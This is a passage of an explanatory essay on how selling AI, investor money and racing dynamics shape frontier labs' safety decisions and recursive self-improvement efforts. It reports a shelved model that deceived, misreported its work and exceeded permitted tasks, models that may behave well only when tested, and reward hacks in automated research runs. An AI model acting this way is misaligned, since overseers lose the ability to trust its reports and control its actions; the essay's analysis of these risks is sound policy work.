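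OpenAI's figures give some idea of how much help a buyer gets. From March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of the gain may come from researchers giving agents different tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% when they wrote code for the software that runs finished models.

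Agents contribute more labour than ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said that the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. A rival that buys an agent therefore gets a lot of engineering but not yet many ideas, although this seems to be changing.

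Google DeepMind has its own agents, and AI writes more than 75% of its production code, but the company found no meaningful overall acceleration of its AI research. Its index of Gemini's abilities has grown by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091, but the difference is not statistically significant. If a company with Google's staff and chips can't clearly detect a speed-up, a smaller rival with a subscription probably won't pull far ahead either. A small rival might still gain proportionally more, because it has fewer engineers.

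Sellers also keep their best tools for themselves. The Indian Express reports that the gains METR found at Anthropic depended on three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. In a poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model, which customers could not buy, than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Selling coding agents therefore probably helps developers who are behind catch up much more than it helps anyone overtake the seller. The danger is that more developers reach the point where they have to be careful.

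Anthropic seems to think its methods would help rivals more than its products do. It sells Claude Code to developers worldwide, but it had most of the key evidence removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because the information could speed up other AI companies.

### Copying, theft and open release

Anyone who can question a model can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The copy is usually weaker but costs much less than the original research. Mowshowitz's newsletter now has a regular section called "Massive Fraudulent Distillation", in which *AI #192* reports that OpenAI fixed a flaw in its API. A company can reduce the risk by selling something weaker than its best system. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that companies would train a large model, keep it private, and distil it into the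 cheaper models they sell.

Distillation needs a product on sale, but other kinds of theft don't. In October, *AI #190* reported that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. *AI #192* described how security researchers entered Anthropic's internal messaging system through flaws in other companies' software. Keeping a system off the market would not have prevented either incident. It might make a company less famous and so less of a target, but a company visibly succeeding at AI research will attract spies anyway.

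A model spreads most widely when its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its abilities. A company that sells access through an API can cut off a customer, but it can't take back published weights. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, reported in October that the American company Reflection AI had released an open-weight model that matched those of the major Chinese laboratories, and that the French company Mistral had announced one as well. Open-weight models are also good enough for experiments in self-improvement, since the highest-scoring successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine used them.

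The spread of these models undermines Yudkowsky's comparison with Tolkien's manuscript. He was imagining an AI designed entirely around one goal. Neural networks are much easier to redirect, because someone who has the weights can train them further on new examples without understanding how the model works. *AI #190* noted that a new Microsoft model appeared to be a version of a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A product also has to be adaptable for customers to want it, and that adaptability makes it more useful to a thief.

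### Proof that AI pays

Corwin wanted to show investors that AI could make money, but if he had succeeded, his competitors' investors would have seen it too.

Direct evidence that profits draw in competitors is hard to find, because people enter the industry for several reasons. Mint says Anthropic's planned share sale is among the largest in history because programmers will pay so much for Claude. Open-weight developers have kept entering the industry, and Meta introduced a new frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October. But impressive research results draw in money too, and Meta was working on AI long before anyone made much from selling chatbots. The evidence for this argument is weaker than for the other arguments against selling.

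New competitors also partly weaken the self-funding argument, because they push prices down and leave each seller with less money for its next system. In October, according to Rike and Buchanan, Anthropic cut the price of its small model Haiku by 90% to match OpenAI's Luna. Cheaper models help everyone who wants to build AI, including people who could not have afforded the old price.

### Using a system without selling it

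A company that refuses to sell a system can still use it, and its own researchers are the people best able to improve it. Using the system internally may even be worth more to the company than selling it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because the research happens on computers and has clear measures of success, and automating it would give them a major competitive advantage.

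Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers what companies would do with AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for their own use. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release such systems, ten expected them not to, four expected them to, and six gave more nuanced answers. The sample was not random, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the answers are more useful for the arguments they contain than as a measure of expert opinion.

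Limited computing power was one of the main reasons for expecting secrecy. A company can use a chip to answer customers or to run its own automated researchers, but not both at once. One former AI company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If so, selling would be the better use of a company's chips only if customers paid more than ten times the computing cost. The main pressure to sell, named by ten interviewees, is that companies need revenue and investors. Several said that laboratories inside large technology companies can more easily afford to keep a system private.

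By 2026 the leading companies sold good models and kept better ones to themselves, at least for several months, so outsiders could not see all of their progress. Mowshowitz noted that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed since 2024, apart from a single jump. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

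*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic has set two as a threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, by the time the company reaches that threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

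Outsiders can examine products that are on sale. In May, Clark (2026) concluded in *Import AI 455* that the pieces needed to automate AI engineering were in place, drawing mainly on published papers and products that AI companies had released. He works at one of those companies, so what he sees there may have influenced his reading of the public evidence. Still, other people can check the same evidence, which they can't do with a model they have never used.

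Internal systems carry their own security risk. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues point out that AI research agents have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Customers' agents don't normally have that access. Someone who secretly took control of a research agent could subtly influence later AI systems. Sarma and colleagues also found that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, or how much computing power they let AI direct.

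The law is also unclear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines how far the European Union's main AI law applies to systems that a company uses only internally. Some of the law's provisions seem to cover internal deployment in general, while others seem to concern only AI research and development.

But a company can make its internal use visible without selling anything. OpenAI voluntarily published its figures on research agents and argues that governments should require AI companies to report such measures. Anthropic let METR inspect its work for 11 weeks. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Such access can fall short, however. In METR's case, Anthropic chose which evidence the public could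 see.

### Which risk is greater?

A company that sells its AI also uses it internally, so selling does not replace internal use. Sales bring in money and spread the technology, and they let outsiders learn something about models that are usually several months old. A company that kept everything private would avoid helping its rivals, but it would need another source of money to fund research on a scale close to OpenAI's.

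Which risk is greater depends on how much improvements in AI speed up further research. If the effect is strong, the greatest danger comes from whatever the leading company is running internally, and its sales matter mainly because they paid for it. A rival with last year's coding agent would be too far behind to make much difference. If the effect is weak, several companies will probably stay close together, and the spread of technology matters more because any one of them could be careless. The evidence from 2026 falls between these cases. Anthropic had a clear speed-up, but Google could not confirm one.

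Internal use seems likely to become a greater risk than sales as AI gets better at research. Companies sell weak systems because those systems are worth more to customers than to their makers, but a system that can replace expensive researchers is worth more inside the company. A rule that restricted only sales would therefore have the least effect on the systems most able to improve themselves.

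### Which parts add most?

A component adds most when buyers can apply it to AI research, change it, and keep it. This gives a rough order:

| What a company sells | What it adds to other people's AI research |
| --- | --- |
| Weights of a strong coding model | The most: buyers can retrain the model, and nobody can take it back |
| Access to a strong coding agent | A great deal of engineering, but few new ideas; the seller can end access |
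| Automatic graders and training tasks | Probably a lot, because self-improving systems need dependable judgement |
| Scaffolds | A moderate amount, but only as far as the buyer's model allows |
| Software for designing chips | Some, but slowly, because manufacturers still have to make the chips |
| Software for one narrow job | Almost nothing beyond the seller's revenue |

Graders are the least certain part of this order, because there is little direct evidence about what they do for buyers. One researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that the key threshold is whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. Once a model can do this, he expected, the time people spend checking would no longer be a major limit on progress. Selling a reliable, general grader of research might therefore help a company's rivals more than selling another agent that does research. Graders for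 a single task, such as checking whether a web page loads, would add very little.

The safest products are also the least useful to the project that sells them. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that six months of work for investors would produce a toy program far off the path to general AI. In the same exchange, he distinguished a spin-off, which a project can hand over to new programmers, from an easy, safe product that becomes the project's main work. He thought the second was a far more dangerous distraction. Webmind's document sorter was closer to the second kind, but it gave competitors nothing that would help them build a mind. A coding agent, by contrast, advances its maker's research, and it helps any rival who buys it for the same reason.

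## How does the need for money affect safety decisions?

A company that sells AI to pay for better AI has obligations to the people who provide the money. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that investors' questions would change how researchers think, an effect that is hard to check. Today's companies have much larger obligations, many of them recorded in dated contracts and share filings.

### How money reaches a safety decision

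The need for money affects safety decisions most simply by creating deadlines. A startup such as Webmind has to show investors something before its money runs out, and large companies have to keep releasing products. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace.

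A fixed launch date shortens safety testing most, because testing comes near the end of development. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests for its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its staff.

Funding also determines which teams get staff and computing power. Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds among computing, expensive researchers and safety. According to Wang and Soni, safety got about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week that the company sampled in July. Nobody knows what share would be enough, and one week can't show a trend.

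Companies also fear their rivals. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. In the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, his explanation is that developers either haven't absorbed the danger or feel "locked in a race" with people they trust less. The newsletter also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying the company is pursuing RSI because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Companies at the frontier get the customers and the investment, so this fear is partly about money. But it would exist without investors, because governments race too.

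Investors can take formal control through votes, seats on the board, or terms that let them take their money back. Founders who promised to put safety first may then lack the power to do so.

### A model of the race

Fear of rivals is the easiest of these to study mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The outcome is safe with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it is a disaster.

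In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose μ is 2, e is 1, team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

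If both teams know both numbers, B can drop every precaution and score 1.1. B loses nothing by doing this, because it considers A's success as bad as a disaster. A must score at least 1.1 to stay ahead, so its safety level can be at most 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

If the enmity is halved to 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.8 and score 0.7. To match that score, B would have to cut its own safety to 0.4, which would give it a 40% chance of success, worth 0.4 to B. Letting A win is worth the same to B, because A has an 80% chance of success and B values A's success at half its own. B therefore has no reason to go below 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1.

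If enmity is again 1 and each team knows only its own capability, each team's best safety level is half its capability. A therefore chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.55. A still wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose total safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would also run an extra 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels out the gain.

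With five teams they no longer cancel. Each team would have won only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, while the gain is the same. Averaged over all possible capabilities, with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
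| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. When μ, the relative importance of capability, is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

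These formulas don't include money, but it probably affects most of the quantities in them. Investors who get nothing if a rival takes the market raise e. Visible profits may attract more teams. Each team can see roughly who is ahead from benchmark scores and revenue figures. Money also buys capability, which can improve safety because a leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions. That is probably the best argument for a careful company raising as much as it can, but it fails if rivals raise just as much, since the lead then stays the same.

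Later models support some of these results better than others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. It also cites Fudenberg and Koh, who studied two firms deciding how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In their model, the firms race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to sustain, which seems to contradict the table.

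The disagreement probably comes from how the 2013 model is set up. Its teams choose once and can't make a deal. Firms that want to go slowly together need to see whether the others are doing the same, and Armstrong and colleagues noted in passing that secrecy can get in the way of trust. So the finding that ignorance is safest isn't a good reason to let AI companies hide their progress.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from real people. Players chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, as Team B does in the example. However, volunteers in a game have much less at stake than a company, and they don't have safety staff who might object.

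### DeepMind: protection inside a larger company

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started in London in 2010 to build AGI, sought safeguards for its work before selling itself to Google. Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to news reports. The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in the magazine 1843 that a contract the two companies drew up before the sale gave this board ultimate control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The companies kept the board's membership secret.

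DeepMind's founders also negotiated with Google for years to get more independence, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. One idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff that spring.

DeepMind was in a weak position to negotiate with Google. It lost about £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. A laboratory that loses this much can't easily leave the company that funds it. Money was therefore probably the deciding factor, but this is an inference from the accounts, and Google may have had other reasons to keep control of its best-known AI laboratory.

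The reasons for two later decisions are clearer. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The post explaining the new principles, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited global competition for leadership in AI. Google did not cite a shortage of money as a reason for either decision.

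The sale let DeepMind do research for years without needing products. But DeepMind lost the power to enforce its own conditions, and nobody outside could enforce them either because they were private.

### OpenAI: from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI, then still purely a nonprofit, promised to stop competing with another careful project that shared its values, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building AGI first. In the racing model, this is a promise to keep e low.

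In March 2019, four months before the licence to Microsoft, OpenAI created a company controlled by its nonprofit that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for those in the first round. Money clearly caused this change, since OpenAI said it needed to pay for computing power and staff.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not enforce its decision because the staff could leave for Microsoft, which had computers ready for them. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Money was one of the employees' motives, because the dismissal put at risk a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued the company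 at about $86 billion. Many were also loyal to Altman or didn't want the company to collapse.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superhuman AI. Kahn reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His is the most direct account of products taking resources from safety work. He left unhappy and may be biased, but he had first-hand knowledge because he had asked for the computing power.

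OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the best-documented case. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale of capital it needed, required ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. Under the reported terms of a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese company SoftBank led a $40 billion round in March 2025 and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

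OpenAI restructured because it needed money. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. On 28 October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the board, and Microsoft held about 27%. OpenAI also removed the cap on investors' returns. Nothing in these documents shows that the restructuring made any particular model less safe.

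Rivals affect OpenAI's safety rules more directly. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version says OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attaches conditions, such as checking that the danger has really changed and announcing the decision publicly. Even so, the rule makes one company's precautions depend partly on another's, as in the racing model.

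David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that people need to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. If he is right, investors and contracts explain only part of the problem, because a company with plenty of money could still be careless.

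### Anthropic: the pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with how it released and sold its models, according to Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026). They registered Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and gave an independent trust the power to elect most of its board. In 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Keeping this promise could have meant pausing while competitors carried on.

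Anthropic weakened its promise in stages. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause even if rivals did not. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the replacement as a set of published goals that the company grades itself against.

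The blog also compares the policy's dates with Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, $183 billion in September 2025, and $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise. By late May it was worth $965 billion. The blogger says these dates don't show that money caused the change, which is correct, because a company growing this fast would have had a high valuation whenever it changed its policy.

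There is better evidence for competition as a cause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the company's own explanation, and Kaplan cited rivals, not investors. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, objected in its newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company another reason to loosen them. Armstrong and colleagues had called the same process a ratchet. It continues because each step makes sense to the company that takes it, and Kaplan may still be right that one company pausing alone would do little good.

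Investors' votes can't explain the change. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus for its public share sale, reports that the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that public shareholders will have no say in how the company runs. A critical forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, had argued that investors influence the trust and the board, and that fundraising and competition drive decisions more than the company's formal safeguards do. The share structure counts against the claim about investor influence but leaves open whether fundraising and competition outweigh the safeguards.

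Anthropic's contracts may affect its safety decisions more than votes do. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and that it can't cancel most of these deals. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. That is between two-thirds and nearly all of the roughly $67 billion a year Anthropic would take in at its third-quarter rate, so it has to keep growing. Its cash and short-term investments, about $131 billion at the end of June, would cover two or three years of payments, but a long pause would still be much more expensive now than in 2023.

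Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, who studies entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety".

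On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published the MisAnthropic Statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes its central charge that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories said that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI but races to build it first, has undercut its own safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving rules. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic's leaders describe their progress on recursive self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's own filing similarly describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next.

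At least 80 prominent people had signed the statement by the first day. According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, more than 1,000 people eventually signed, including Nobel laureates. Some signatories want AI to slow down and others want it to go faster, so they probably don't agree on what is wrong. As Exame pointed out, the statement is an accusation about conduct and not a test of Anthropic's models. The February change to the pledge is on record, but the motive given in the statement, a "reckless attempt to amass power", is the signatories' interpretation.

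Anthropic did not immediately answer The National. In October it had declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times, citing rules that limit what a company may say around a share sale. But that month Amodei had replied to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed choices that had required sacrifices from the company: supporting a California safety law, filtering out biological weapons information very aggressively, delaying its Mythos model, clashing with the Department of War, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

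Calvin had also objected to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment is true in the racing model, where only the winner's precautions count. But every team in the race can make the same claim, including one that has just dropped its precautions to get ahead.

### When money favours caution

In the racing model, safety is only a cost, but a company can also lose customers by selling a model that misbehaves. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks. Saachi Jain,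 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. OpenAI still held it back just before its developer conference, which is good evidence that companies don't always release a model just to meet a launch date.

It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will put safety ahead of money. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the company went without one upgrade for a month or two. Customers would also have noticed the faults, and they don't want to pay for an agent that lies about its work or uses outside services without permission. Safety and product quality both favored the same decision, so an outsider can't tell which one determined it.

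OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra in August is a better test because the main danger was to people who weren't its customers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It launched the model on 3 September, 27 days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then classed the model as critical and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI did make a sacrifice to protect other people, but a fairly small one.

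EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a new base model to improve its defences against theft. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow it down against competitors and reduce its revenue growth. But the weights of a frontier model are also the company's most valuable property, so it had a commercial reason to protect them too.

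Investors sometimes push for caution. OpenAI halted plans for a sexually explicit version of its chatbot in 2026. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, citing the Financial Times, reports that both employees and investors had worried about minors and about users becoming emotionally dependent. Such problems could quickly embarrass a company or lead to lawsuits. There is less reason to expect investors to worry about a slow loss of control over AI research, which might harm everyone but would not show up in quarterly reports.

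Customers also have trouble judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic told investors that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI, but in the same filing it called the returns on its safety spending unclear, and buyers reward the reliability they can see. Anthropic also warned that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which limits the company's ability to judge their safety. If Anthropic can't always tell a safe model from one that behaves well only under observation, its customers can't either, and a competitor that skipped the difficult checks could sell a product that looked just as good.

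Forgoing commercial income also has drawbacks. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied mostly on donations and never had to please customers. In December 2020 it told its supporters that its main line of research had largely failed, and it later turned to policy and public argument. The institute was better funded by then than in its early years, so a shortage of money doesn't explain this. But it had no frontier models to study and little influence over the companies that had them.

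Groups that rely on donations may also depend on the companies they want to criticise. CAIS describes Anthropic's leadership as "roughly" the only funder of organisations working on AI safety, and argues that this discourages those organisations from speaking against the company. That is an exaggeration, since other large donors exist and CAIS managed to organise its statement. But Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and the stock market sale has made those shares easier to turn into grants. Many of the people best able to judge whether Anthropic is careful could soon work for organisations that its co-founders fund.

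## What happens when investors fund self-improving AI directly?

OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and also sell products. Some newer companies, which journalists call neolabs, ask investors to fund only research, or at least to fund research first. According to a 2026 count by The Economist, cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, 29 neolabs had started up in two years and raised $23 billion between them, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial.

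Most neolabs are not trying to build a seed AI, but two come close. Recursive wants to build an AI that improves itself by doing AI research. Safe Superintelligence set out to build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, without releasing anything first.

### Recursive: funded before it had results

Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a $4.65 billion valuation. GV (formerly Google Ventures) and Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. Recursive's chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce. Co-founder Jeff Clune and four employees worked together on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

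As GV summarizes the pitch, AI is code and AI can now write code, so AI can improve itself. The system would find its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. The first target is an AI with the abilities of "50,000 PhDs", which would start with the science of AI and later move on to drugs, batteries and fusion power. This is close to Yudkowsky's original idea, because the system would improve itself before doing useful work.

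Recursive is also close to UberTool, the imaginary company Hanson used in 2008 to ask what could persuade an investor to fund a burst of self-improvement. Recursive's investors didn't need much persuading about the technology. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company had not published any technical results when it launched, so there were mostly the founders' records to judge.

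A bet like this can make sense to someone who thinks it will probably fail. Suppose an investor expects Recursive to be worth $10 trillion if it succeeds. Ignoring the wait and the shares that later investors would take, $4.65 billion is a fair price if its chance of success is about 1 in 2,150. The investor can lose only the money invested, whether the company simply fails or causes a disaster. The harm from a disaster would fall on everyone, so it hardly affects the price.

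In July, Recursive committed $410 million, about two-thirds of its money, to a multi-year contract for computing power from Amazon Web Services. *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has about 25 staff and describes this as the smallest such deal it will sign. Socher said the company cares "less about headcount and more about agent count". Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving programs for more than three decades, similarly told Der Spiegel that the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power.

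Even if each of Recursive's 25 staff cost $2 million a year, the remaining $240 million would pay them for nearly five years. Computing costs could force the company to raise more money much sooner, especially if every later contract is bigger than this one.

The contract is still small compared with those of the companies Recursive wants to overtake. If it runs for three years, it buys about $137 million of computing a year, while Anthropic's cloud contracts come to at least $45 billion a year if the payments are even. Anthropic uses much of that to serve customers, but if only a tenth went to research, it would still have about 33 times as much as Recursive. In the earlier growth model, with λ = 0.6, Recursive's research would then run about eight times slower with equally good software. Recursive would need much better ideas to make up the difference.

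### What Recursive's system has done

Recursive published its first results a month after the launch, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Its system proposes a change, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It runs many such threads at once and combines the promising ones. The company tried it on three public benchmarks:

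| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 low-level programs that run on AI chips (1.0 is the estimated limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text. The previous best on that task came from a public project by several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Their solution needed roughly 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to reach the same quality. The gain on the second task was under 3%, but people had been competing on it for two years.

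Recursive ran the five-minute task again, starting from a deliberately plain model. The system improved the model's score from 1.059 to 0.9344, again slightly better than the public project. Recursive warned that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered the techniques on its own, because its language models may already have contained knowledge of them. The best solutions combined many small changes to the model's design and training, which fits Hanson's view that effective tools depend on many small insights.

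The company also guarded against reward hacks, which are tricks that raise the score without improving the model. It removed minor ones from the public project's best solution before comparing that solution with its own. It also checked whether its own system's gains came from tricks or luck, and released material from the runs so others could inspect them. Lenat had the same problem with Eurisko's self-crediting rule and dealt with it by hand.

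These are good results, but Recursive chose tasks that suit this kind of search because they have clear scores and give results in minutes. Most research on large models has neither advantage. None of the three scores measures whether the system got better at research, which would make the process recursive. A control like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, in which the original agent made all the changes, would test Recursive's central claim better than another record would.

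In August 2026, four people who were leaving Google started a similar company, Discovery Loop. Techstrong's *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) describes its plan to run thousands of experimental cycles in parallel, beginning with machine-learning research. The company would use the system itself first, then extend it to medicine, materials, energy and engineering. Investors can now fund at least two companies that plan to work in this order.

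### Recursive's case for going ahead

Socher thinks the term RSI should apply only when coming up with ideas, carrying them out and checking them all run automatically. He considers asking one AI to improve another to be only improvement. Full automation makes Recursive's goal riskier than the AI-assisted research at larger companies, because nobody would have to approve each step.

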